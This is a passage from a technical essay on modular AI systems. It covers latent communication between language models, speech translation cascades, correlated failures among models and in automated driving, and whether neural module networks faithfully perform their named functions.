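The main challenge to this evidence concerns how to measure similarity. A local measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours two models share. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between items at once. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that such scores can rise simply because models are larger, or because researchers compare many layers and report a summary such as the best match. According to *What Converges in the Platonic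 Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they estimated this effect by randomly shuffling the items and subtracting the similarity that remained. After this correction, larger models still shared more nearest neighbours, but the growth in global similarity, which also depends on how close items are to one another, largely disappeared.

If two modules agree on which items are neighbours, that may be enough for one to look up documents related to the other's vector. The method of reference items also requires them to agree on the similarity values, because it passes those values between modules.

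Global convergence remains an open question. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. However, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained ones were more alike (a CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity comes from shared architecture. The convergence it did find was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. If that holds generally, it should be easier for modules to share a description of a scan than a half-finished diagnosis.

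*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the evidence for convergence is overwhelming, but that there is no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) separates the claim that models converge on a single underlying reality from the more modest claim that they converge on a similar statistical model of their data. An interface between two modules requires only the modest claim to be true, so it doesn't depend on settling the question.

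### Language models that exchange caches

For their Cache-to-Cache system, Fu and colleagues trained a network called a fuser to add a converted version of one model's cache to another's, keeping both language models frozen. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was the sender and Qwen3-0.6B, the receiver in the main tests, passing caches was 5.4 points more accurate on average than passing text. It was also faster. On one benchmark, a question took 0.45 seconds with caches and 1.6 seconds with text, including 1.3 seconds for the sender to write its message.

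Their other experiments make it possible to work out where the accuracy came from. The table shows averages over the same four benchmarks.

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, fine-tuned on the fuser's training data | 41.5% |
| Receiver with a text message from the sender | 42.6% |
| Receiver fused with a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver fused with the sender | 48.0% |

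Of the 11 points gained over the receiver alone, about 4.6 came from fine-tuning, another 4.9 from fusing the receiver with itself, and only about 1.5 from using a different model. The text version had no training, while the fuser had 478 million trainable parameters, nearly as many as the receiver. The gains were also smaller for larger receivers, so these results are weak evidence about frontier models.

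Each pair of models needs a separate fuser for each direction, so ten models that all communicate would need 90 fusers. Retraining one model could make 18 of them obsolete. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids training fusers by averaging two models' caches directly, but the caches must have the same dimensions, and its tests used only Qwen3 models with the same tokenizer.

Copies of one model can share caches without a fuser. In LatentMAS, the system described in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver all use the same weights. Each of the first three feeds its last internal vector back in as its next input, typically for 40 to 80 steps, then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. Zou and colleagues report that, compared with the same team using text, LatentMAS was 2.8 percent more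 accurate, ran about four times as fast and used 70.8 percent fewer output tokens.

Later studies have cast doubt on the accuracy gain. In *LatentLens*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added the parts of LatentMAS one at a time and tested each version on seven benchmarks. In the second row below, the last agent saw the earlier agents' instructions but none of their thinking.

| Setup | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
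|---|---|---|
| Single model | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Team instructions, no messages | 79.2% | 81.6% |
| Team passing vectors | 72.9% | 64.2% |
| Team passing text | 80.6% | 83.0% |

The team instructions improved results slightly even without messages, but adding the vectors made results worse. Scores fell most in programming, where Qwen3-8B dropped from 81.7 to 29.9 percent on one benchmark and wrote many invalid programs. Much of the decline came from a matrix that converts the model's output vectors into the form its input layer expects. The conversion is almost exact in Qwen3-4B, which uses the same table of word vectors for input and output. Qwen3-8B uses two separate tables, and the conversion error is 92 percent as large as the vectors the matrix is meant to reproduce. Removing the matrix restored most of Qwen3-8B's performance, although Zou and colleagues had found that the matrix helped.

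Yang and colleagues used default settings while Zou and colleagues tuned theirs, which may explain part of the disagreement. Different baselines explain some of it too. In both studies, the Qwen3-4B team that passes vectors scored between 66 and 67 percent on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. But the single model scored 47.7 percent in Zou's tests and 68.0 percent in Yang's, so the team looks much better than the single model in Zou's study and slightly worse in Yang's.

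Even a real gain doesn't prove that the receiver uses what the sender computed. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver the sender's cache from a different question. On MedQA, Qwen3-8B scored 75.2 percent with the right cache and 74.8 percent with the wrong one. Replacing the cache with zeros lowered its score by 14.7 points. The model apparently benefited from a well-formed cache, whatever question it came from.

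The result was different when only the sender had the necessary information. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a list of made-up facts and asked the receiver about them. With LatentMAS, the receiver answered every question correctly, compared with about 24 percent when the cache came from an irrelevant list. The LatentMAS cache includes the sender's whole input as well as its later thoughts, so passing it on is close to giving the receiver the list. Cache-to-Cache did no better with the right facts than with the wrong ones, though the test is a little harsh on it because its fuser was trained on cases where both models received the same question. KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers, scored about 32 percent with the right cache and 23 percent with the wrong one. Putting the facts in the receiver's prompt as text worked almost every time.

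In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that the two effects can also oppose each other. On 100 school mathematics problems, receiving any message lowered the score of LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B by 6.2 points, while the message's content raised it by 5.2, for a net loss of only 1 point. On harder problems, the system gained 15 points, and it kept more than half of that gain when the message came from another question.

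### The price of an unreadable interface

Vectors can carry by far the most information of the four interfaces. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under an assumption about how models encode concepts, one internal vector in Qwen3-8B could hold as much as 377 tokens of text. This capacity also makes vectors hard to supervise. If the scan reader sends a sentence, a doctor can notice that it names the wrong lung. If it sends a cache instead, the doctor sees only the general model's final decision, and a mistake could have come from either model or from the conversion between them.

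LatentMAS has a debug mode that turns the agents' vectors into text. This can help engineers find faults, but the next agent uses the vectors themselves, so the text may leave out whatever influenced that agent most.

Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could protect privacy because they contain no explicit text. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with made-up facts suggests otherwise, since anyone with a compatible model could recover everything on the sender's list. A message that people can't read can therefore hide information from those responsible for a system while leaving it available to an attacker.

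The audits suggest that designers often give up readability for little in return. In Yang's tests, when both models could see the question, text did as well as caches or better, and the main advantage of caches was speed. The case for caches is stronger when a module holds information that is hard to put into words, such as the texture of a shadow on a scan. These experiments didn't test that, because the private facts were all already in words.

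### What speech translation loses by going through text

Speech carries a lot that is hard to put into words, and researchers have built speech translation systems both with and without a text step. In a cascade, one module transcribes the speech and a second translates the transcript. A direct model uses a single network to turn speech into translated text. A newer type, the speech language model, connects an audio encoder to a general language model through a small trained layer. Like a cascade, it is made of parts, but they exchange vectors instead of words.

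The transcript that a speech recogniser passes to a translator leaves out tone, emphasis and emotion. In French, "Tu viens" can be a statement or a question depending only on intonation, so the recogniser has to choose the punctuation, and the translator can't check the choice. The transcript also usually omits how confident the recogniser was in each word.

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 cascades, four direct models and six speech language models on 16 benchmarks. The table shows automatic quality scores for translation from English. Human judges agree with a 2-point difference in these scores about 90 percent of the time.

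| System | Type | FLEURS | CoVoST2 | EuroParl-ST | WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary + Aya | Cascade | 93.6 | 86.4 | 92.3 | 66.1 |
| Seamless + Aya | Cascade | 93.2 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| Voxtral | Speech language model | 94.7 | 85.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Speech language model | 94.4 | 87.7 | 91.8 | 66.3 |
| Seamless | Direct | 88.6 | 87.4 | 77.1 | 26.6 |

Papi and colleagues conclude that cascades are the most reliable choice overall, though the newest speech language models match or beat them in some cases. The other four speech language models mostly did worse. The comparison did not control for compute, and the best systems of both types were also the largest.

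The two cascades in the table use the same translator and the same interface. On WMT, which consists of YouTube clips with background noise, replacing one recogniser with the other changes the score by almost 30 points. The translator can still process the new recogniser's text, but it can't recover words that the recogniser got wrong. Being able to swap modules also helped reduce the cascades' gender bias, which came mainly from the translator. Using Tower+ instead of Gemma 3 greatly reduced the bias without any change to the recogniser.

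Results since then depend on the language and the measure. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) found that direct and speech language models consistently beat cascades on Nigerian languages, where there is little training data and recognition errors carry over into the translation. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tested systems that also speak the translation. On one set of recordings, a cascade of three modules scored 0.646 for the quality of its text, while Qwen3-Omni scored 0.838. When the researchers scored a transcript of the spoken output instead, a cascade of two modules came first. Cascades are still used at the main research competition for speech translation. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes one of them. Its builders chose a cascade because cascades had done best the year before and because the design let them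 pick each component.

A model without a text step may still not use the information that text leaves out. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, compared speech language models with cascades on understanding speech. For each open speech model, Billa built a matching cascade from the Whisper recogniser and the same language model that the speech model contained. When Ultravox and its matching cascade both misclassified a news story, they gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time. Billa could also read a transcript out of the speech models' internal vectors, and the models needed that information to do the task, so they were in effect still turning speech into text.

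A cascade scored 51.8 percent at recognising emotions in dialogue from the television series *Friends*, while the three open speech models scored between 30.2 and 43.6 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, matched the cascade on emotion and beat it at detecting sarcasm (68.1 to 60.0 percent). So the information the cascade lost was useful, but most of these models, which are now old, didn't use it. When background voices were as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative fell by 10.2 points, compared with 2.6 for the cascade.

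Even a field as simple as a transcript can mean two things. It could record exactly what the speaker said, including every "um" and false start, or the sentence the speaker meant to say. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) tested two speech recognisers, Whisper and Canary, against both kinds of transcript. Whisper got 20.3 percent of the words wrong against the exact version and 22.3 percent against the cleaned-up one, while Canary got 15.7 and 25.0 percent wrong. Both therefore keep some hesitations and drop others, so the translation module can't determine which kind of transcript it has received.

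One of Billa's examples shows how losing a speech recogniser's uncertainty can lead to a wrong answer. A question about a "mountie" on a subway has the answer Toronto, because Mounties are Canadian police. The recogniser heard "Amante", and the language model, without the clue to Canada, answered New York. *DirectSpeech2LLM* (2026) describes a system called LegoSLM that passes on the recogniser's probabilities instead of a single transcript. With LegoSLM, if the recogniser had given "Amante" 55 percent and "mountie" 45, the language model would have received a blend of the vectors for both, and the rest of the question might have helped it identify the right word.

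People can't read a blend of vectors, but a recogniser could instead send both words and their probabilities as structured data. That message is longer, but it records the uncertainty in a form that a person can check. The scan reader's 70 percent could be preserved in the same way, provided the general model has learned to take such numbers into account.

### Deciding where to cut

Billa's measure of what a transcript loses also helps with deciding where one module should end and the next begin. With $A$ for the audio, $T$ for the transcript and $Y$ for the right answer, the loss is

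$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ again measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The loss is close to zero for a factual question and larger for sarcasm. A good place to cut is therefore one where a short message keeps nearly everything the next module needs, which is also what Simon's weak links between groups and the small $b$ in the theorem for modular networks require.

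What a module should pass on depends on the task, however, and designers usually have to choose before they know every task the system will face. A hospital that built its system to detect nodules might later want to use the same scans to assess bone density. If the scan reader passes on only nodules, the general model has no information about the bones, and somebody has to add a field to the reader's output or a second specialist to the system.

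Modular systems can be designed in too many ways to test them all. Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026), in *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, list eight common ways of connecting modules, which designers can combine. A system with four roles and ten candidate models for each has 10,000 possible configurations, and the choice of thresholds adds more. In three case studies, their modular systems came within 2.5 to 4 points of a single model's accuracy while reducing response time by up to 60 percent and cost by up to 71 percent. They list finding good configurations automatically as an unsolved problem.

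## Whether modules contain failures

An error might stop at any boundary between modules, and the claim that modular systems are more robust depends on this. A mathematical argument for the claim comes from automated driving, where a system must fail so rarely that nobody can measure its failure rate by testing alone.

### The argument from multiplying failure rates

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) compares a single network that turns sensor data directly into driving commands with a system of separate modules. Both researchers work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems.

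Confirming a failure rate of ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, however the developers trained the system. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a system fails on one input in a million or two in a million. Even at the worse rate, the first failure takes 500,000 inputs on average to appear, so a much shorter test will probably find no failures at either rate.

For fatal crashes this number is very large. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, assumed that people will expect automated cars to cause at most a tenth as many deaths as human drivers. They calculated that directly proving a car's perception system meets this standard would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros to label. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that direct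 validation would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

Testing is much cheaper if a harmful failure requires several modules to fail on the same input. Let $z_t$ be the event that module $t$ fails. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the failures approximately independent if, for some $c$ close to 1,

$$P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}) \leq c\,P(z_t)$$

In words, learning that the earlier modules have failed raises the chance that the next one fails by a factor of at most $c$. Multiplying these probabilities for all $T$ modules gives

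$$P(\text{all } T \text{ modules fail}) \leq c^T \, P(z_1)\,P(z_2)\cdots P(z_T)$$

In the paper's example, three modules each fail once in a million inputs and $c$ is 1.1. The bound is $1.1^3 \times (10^{-6})^3$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. Engineers only have to test each module to a failure rate of one in a million. By another formula in the paper, about 16 million examples without a failure are enough to establish that rate for all three with 95 percent confidence. Confirming a rate of $10^{-18}$ directly would take around a billion billion examples.

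The result depends almost entirely on $c$. If the three modules fail on exactly the same inputs, the second and third fail whenever the first does, and the combined rate is one in a million again. Most real cases lie somewhere in between. For two modules with the same failure rate $p$, the chance that both fail is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide). With $p$ at one in a million, a correlation of just 0.01 makes joint failures about 10,000 times as common as independence would. Keeping $c$ down to 1.1 requires a correlation of at most one in ten million.

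Engineers can't easily check that the correlation is so low, because showing that two modules fail together less than once in a billion inputs would take billions of examples, the kind of test the argument was meant to avoid. So they have to rely partly on reasons to expect the modules to fail independently. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue, for instance, that a car in a dangerous position is usually close and therefore easier to detect than a car elsewhere in the image. That is plausible for ordinary traffic, but an overturned lorry across the lane is both dangerous and hard to recognise.

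### Parts in parallel and parts in series

Failure rates multiply only when modules work in parallel, so that one can do the job if another fails. In many modular AI systems, the modules work in series, and each needs the previous one's output. If ten steps each succeed 99 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 percent, of the time. A chain of 100 such steps succeeds only 37 percent of the time. (The error amplification that researchers measured in agent teams is different, since it estimated extra work rather than this kind of accumulation.)

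Correlation has the opposite effect in a series. If all ten steps fail on the same 1 percent of inputs, the chain still succeeds 99 percent of the time. Using a different model for each step therefore does not by itself protect the chain, and could increase the number of inputs on which at least one step fails.

Real systems mix the two arrangements. A hospital might have three models read every scan, but if one coordinator handles all their findings and gets 1 percent of cases wrong, the system can't be more than 99 percent reliable. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's full calculation also combines the two, multiplying failure rates within each safety function, such as avoiding other vehicles or avoiding pedestrians, and then adding the results across functions.

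The same modules can be in parallel for one kind of error and in series for another. Suppose any of a car's three sensing systems can trigger the brakes. The car misses a pedestrian only if all three do, but it brakes needlessly if any one raises a false alarm. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* therefore analyses missed dangers and false alarms separately. If the car brakes only when at least two of the three systems agree, it has some protection against both errors. With the numbers from the earlier example, the bound on each error is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$, which is much higher than $10^{-18}$ but far below one in a million.

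According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, requires each redundant channel to meet the original safety requirement by itself before its developers can work to a lower integrity level. The standard doesn't let engineers simply multiply the channels' failure probabilities.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

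A panel of language models is a parallel arrangement, so its reliability depends on how often its members make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

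Buying models from different companies does less to prevent shared mistakes than one might expect. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in newer models, which they used as judges to decide which of two responses was better. They converted the average correlation between judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent judges:

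$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

The table shows their results on 400 pairs of responses. The three judges from different companies were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
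| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so their $c$ is about 7.7 instead of 1.1. The table also shows that accuracy doesn't depend only on independence, because the three strongest judges voted more accurately than the more varied panel of eleven. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the three averaged 71 percent accuracy alone, but their majority vote was only 68 percent accurate.

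Other studies also found that stronger models share more of their mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, pairing each only with models from other developers. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The remaining similarity was greater among more capable models.

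Programming provides a partial counterexample. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. But most of those other models were weaker, and Hossain and colleagues found that a frontier judge and a small open one shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07). The results are compatible if strong models share many errors with one another but fewer with weak ones.

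In Nogueira's experiment, voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Engineers would most want redundancy for unusual inputs, such as the largest values a program had to accept, but it helped least there because the programs' failures overlapped more.

### What voting removes and what it leaves

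In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the same idea with people. Twenty-seven programmers separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using models from several developers and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the entrance test.

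On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. When the specification required the smallest circle containing three points, many programs mistakenly calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language or the agent often didn't change which inputs caused a failure.

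Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Of all the possible groups of three, 68 percent never failed. The rest failed on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419. Voting removed the scattered failures, including those of the bad program, but almost none of the shared ones.

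### Why models share mistakes

Overlapping training data is the most obvious explanation for different models making the same mistakes. If hundreds of websites repeat the same wrong date for a change in the law, models from three companies can all learn it. Models trained on one another's answers can also learn the mistakes in them.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) supports this explanation. Four families of models answered questions about 300 writing systems, and all four overestimated and underestimated the same features by similar amounts. Their developers and training methods differed, but they all learned from text gathered from the web. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Neither study varied the training data, so neither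 can show that shared data caused the overlap.

Gottschalk and colleagues directly tested, on a small scale, whether models trained on separate data still fail on the same inputs. They used networks that classify simple images. Even when the networks also had different architectures and starting weights, their errors had a correlation close to 0.6, so shared training examples can't be the only cause of shared errors. A smudged 7 that looks like a 1 will mislead almost any network, and a well-written wrong option in a multiple-choice test may have the same effect on language models.

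Models sometimes appear to share an error because the test's answer key is wrong. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models were marked wrong on the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, but some of the answers they agreed on were correct. Faulty answer keys probably explain only a small part of the overlap in errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, removing the suspect questions changed the shared error by only about 5 percent.

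Hossain and colleagues tested whether training on preferences makes models fail alike. The training slightly reduced the correlation between the failures of three small models, so it doesn't seem to explain the high correlation among frontier models. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of the trend in their data, and that switching to a different kind of network may not be enough to reverse the trend.

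Designers can at least choose models whose errors overlap less. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used file compression to compare how 38 models write. If compressing two models' answers together saves a lot of space, the answers share many patterns. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much agreement beyond chance in their errors as the pairs that wrote most alike (0.086 compared with 0.167). Even the most different pairs did not fail independently, which helps explain how all 67 models in Chen's pool could miss the same 5.2 percent of mathematics questions.

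### Automated driving

Cars can have a kind of redundancy that language models lack, because they can measure the same scene in physically different ways. AnandTech's *An Exclusive Interview with Mobileye CEO Prof. Amnon Shashua* describes one system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar. Gottschalk and colleagues gave networks different views of a three-dimensional digit as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than other methods did, but the errors were still far from independent.

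Mobileye's modular design, which it calls compound AI, separates sensing, planning and acting, and adds exact calculations such as the time until two vehicles would collide. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) present the choice between modules and a single network as a trade-off between two kinds of error. The module boundaries that engineers choose may leave out something important about the road, while a single network may fit its training data too closely and fail in new situations.

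Tesla relies on cameras and trains its system end to end, from images to driving commands. The British company Wayve also favors end-to-end learning. Waymo has a hybrid system, with large learned networks inside a modular design. Mobileye, a competitor, classes Waymo's system as compound AI built around lidar, though the categories overlap. Mobileye accepts end-to-end driving as one of several parallel paths, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye*. GM's *Compound AI* describes the industry as converging on designs that keep end-to-end learning but restore some structure, so that engineers can inspect and validate the system.

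Waymo has the strongest published safety record of these companies. By Waymo's own count, over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries, than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives its result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

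Even over the whole distance Waymo has driven, a difference in deaths between Waymo and human drivers would be hard to detect, as the 1/ε argument predicts. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that an average driver in Germany causes at most one death per 250 million kilometres. At that rate, human drivers would have caused fewer than two deaths over Waymo's distance.

Tesla's figures are less favorable and much harder to interpret. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the driverless Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service. But according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of these happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour, and the two that caused injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver on board. Eight crashes also mean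 little without the mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that companies must report crashes but not miles driven.

Tesla's much larger fleet of privately owned cars uses a supervised version of the software, for which the company says major collisions are nine times rarer than with human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, disputes this and calculates that crashes have recently grown faster than miles driven. The share of those miles on city streets and other non-highway roads also rose, from 36 to 42 percent, which could explain some of the increase. The crash rate of supervised cars doesn't show how often the software would have failed alone, because the human driver acts as a redundant module.

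A comparison between Waymo and Tesla can't isolate the effect of modularity, because the companies also differ in their sensors, maps and operating areas. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Location matters even for one company. Archer (2026) reports in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* that the safety gap between robotaxis and human drivers varies by city and is widest in Phoenix. Waymo's record shows that a partly modular system can be much safer than human drivers where it operates. Testing whether the modules are responsible would require running a modular and an end-to-end system with the same sensors on the same roads. These figures don't cover Mobileye's or Wayve's systems.

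### Failures that belong to no single module

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula for the whole system has one more term, the probability that the system fails even though every module works. They assume this probability is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. But a system can also fail this way because of how its modules interact.

Suppose a car's detector labels each object and reports its position. A second module tracks each object's movement and starts a new track whenever the label changes. A third brakes for any object whose track leads into the car's path. A person pushing a bicycle crosses the road, and the detector reasonably switches between "cyclist" and "pedestrian". Each switch erases the track, so the system never has enough history to predict where the person is going. The car doesn't brake, even though every module has met its specification.

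Modules that fit together perfectly can still cause harm. A hospital's scan reader might report every nodule of at least 3 millimetres, as its specification requires, and a second module might order a biopsy for every reported nodule, as the hospital's rules require. The hospital would then perform thousands of unnecessary biopsies. Adding a second scan reader wouldn't help, because it would follow the same specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about panels of models that check software. However many models a panel has, they judge the software against a specification that they did not write and cannot question. Ron and colleagues traced some of the agents' shared failures to an ambiguous passage about angles in the specification that every agent had received.

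These examples favor end-to-end training in one respect. If developers train a whole network on the final outcome, training penalizes the whole network for failing to brake, including whatever part does the tracking. Developers who train each module to meet its own target may never measure the mismatch between modules. They can measure it by also testing the assembled system, but for very rare failures they again need about 1/ε examples.

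The usual reply is that a modular system makes such faults easier to find. An engineer who replays the drive can see the track disappear each time the label changes. A single network may contain no explicit track, so the same fault could remain hidden until it causes a crash. Modules also allow checks while the system runs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a simple safety channel that ignores comfort and takes over if the main driving channel doesn't respond adequately to a danger.

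These checks work better when the checker makes different mistakes from the module it checks. In the chain of ten steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time, suppose a checker catches 90 percent of the errors at every step and never rejects a correct result. If repeating a step after a caught error always succeeds, the chain's success rate rises from 90 to 99 percent. But if the checker misses half of the errors because it makes the same ones, and catches 90 percent of the rest, the rate rises only to about 95 percent.

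Language models that check one another can miss mistakes they share. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A stopping-distance calculation or a proof checker like Lean is less likely to share a model's mistakes, because it hasn't learned from the same examples. But a stopping-distance calculation can't protect a pedestrian whom no sensor has detected.

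## Whether modular systems are easier to interpret

Engineers can trust a stopping-distance calculation partly because they know exactly what it computes. Advocates of modular AI hope for some of the same clarity in systems whose modules are learned. People may want to understand three things about such a system:

- what each module computes
- what passes between the modules
- why the whole system behaved as it did

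Understanding what passes between modules, what each module computes, or why the whole system behaves as it does doesn't necessarily help with the other two. Suppose a hospital's system decides that a patient with a lung nodule needs no follow-up. The log shows that the scan reader reported an 8-millimetre nodule with a confidence of 0.7, so the engineers know what passed between the modules. But the scan reader might have based its 0.7 partly on a label in the corner of the image that identifies the clinic, in which case the engineers are wrong about what the module computes. Even if the scan reader works as they believe, they still don't know why the coordinator decided against a follow-up. If changing the patient's age in the record changes the decision, they have learned something about why the system behaved as it did, without learning how either model works.

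### Modules that don't do what their names say

Neural module networks were an early attempt to make a learned system's reasoning visible. Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, built one that answers questions about pictures by assembling a new network for each question. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", it works like this:

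1. A grammar parser turns the question into a plan that says which modules to use and how to connect them.
2. One module marks the red shapes on a map of the picture, and another marks the circles.
3. The next module shifts the marks for the circles upwards, so that they cover the area above each circle.
4. Another module finds where these marks overlap the red shapes.
5. The last module answers yes if there is any overlap.

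Later versions gave the modules names that sound like instructions. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) has `find` and `describe`, and *Learning to Reason* (2017) has `find`, `filter` and `count`. The 2017 paper bases the names on each module's "potential functionality". The word "potential" is appropriate because modules like these usually learn only from whether the final answer is right, so a module may not do what its name suggests.

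Even in the original system, the plan didn't show everything that influenced the answer. The system combined the modules' prediction with that of a separate network, which received the question but not the picture. If someone asked about the colour of a bear, this network could predict brown.

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether modules performed the functions they were named for. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the system runs the program `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. The module `find` should select every dog, and `filter` should keep only the black ones. In one example the system gave the right answer even though `find` had also filtered by color, missing a dog that wasn't black.

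The researchers had experts mark the objects that each module should select in 536 examples. They then scored the modules' faithfulness, meaning how closely each module performs the operation it is named for, from 0 to 1. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the modules could only choose among boxes that an object detector had drawn.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
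| Modules, with a flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Modules, with a simpler `count` | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with early training for `find` and `filter` | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module seeing only its own words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible `count` module received the visual details of each object, so it could learn to find and filter objects itself. The simpler version received only the other modules' selections and the positions of the boxes, so the other modules had to do more of the finding and filtering. Word vectors caused a similar problem. In the phrase "red car", a language model's vector for "car" also contains information about "red", so `find[car]` can learn to find only red cars, which makes `filter[red]` redundant. Hiding the other words from each module reduced this problem.

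The most faithful network was 2.5 points less accurate than the least faithful one, and its modules still reached only about half the faithfulness they could have. They were much more faithful for common objects than for rare ones, scoring 0.71 for dogs and 0.05 for safety pins.

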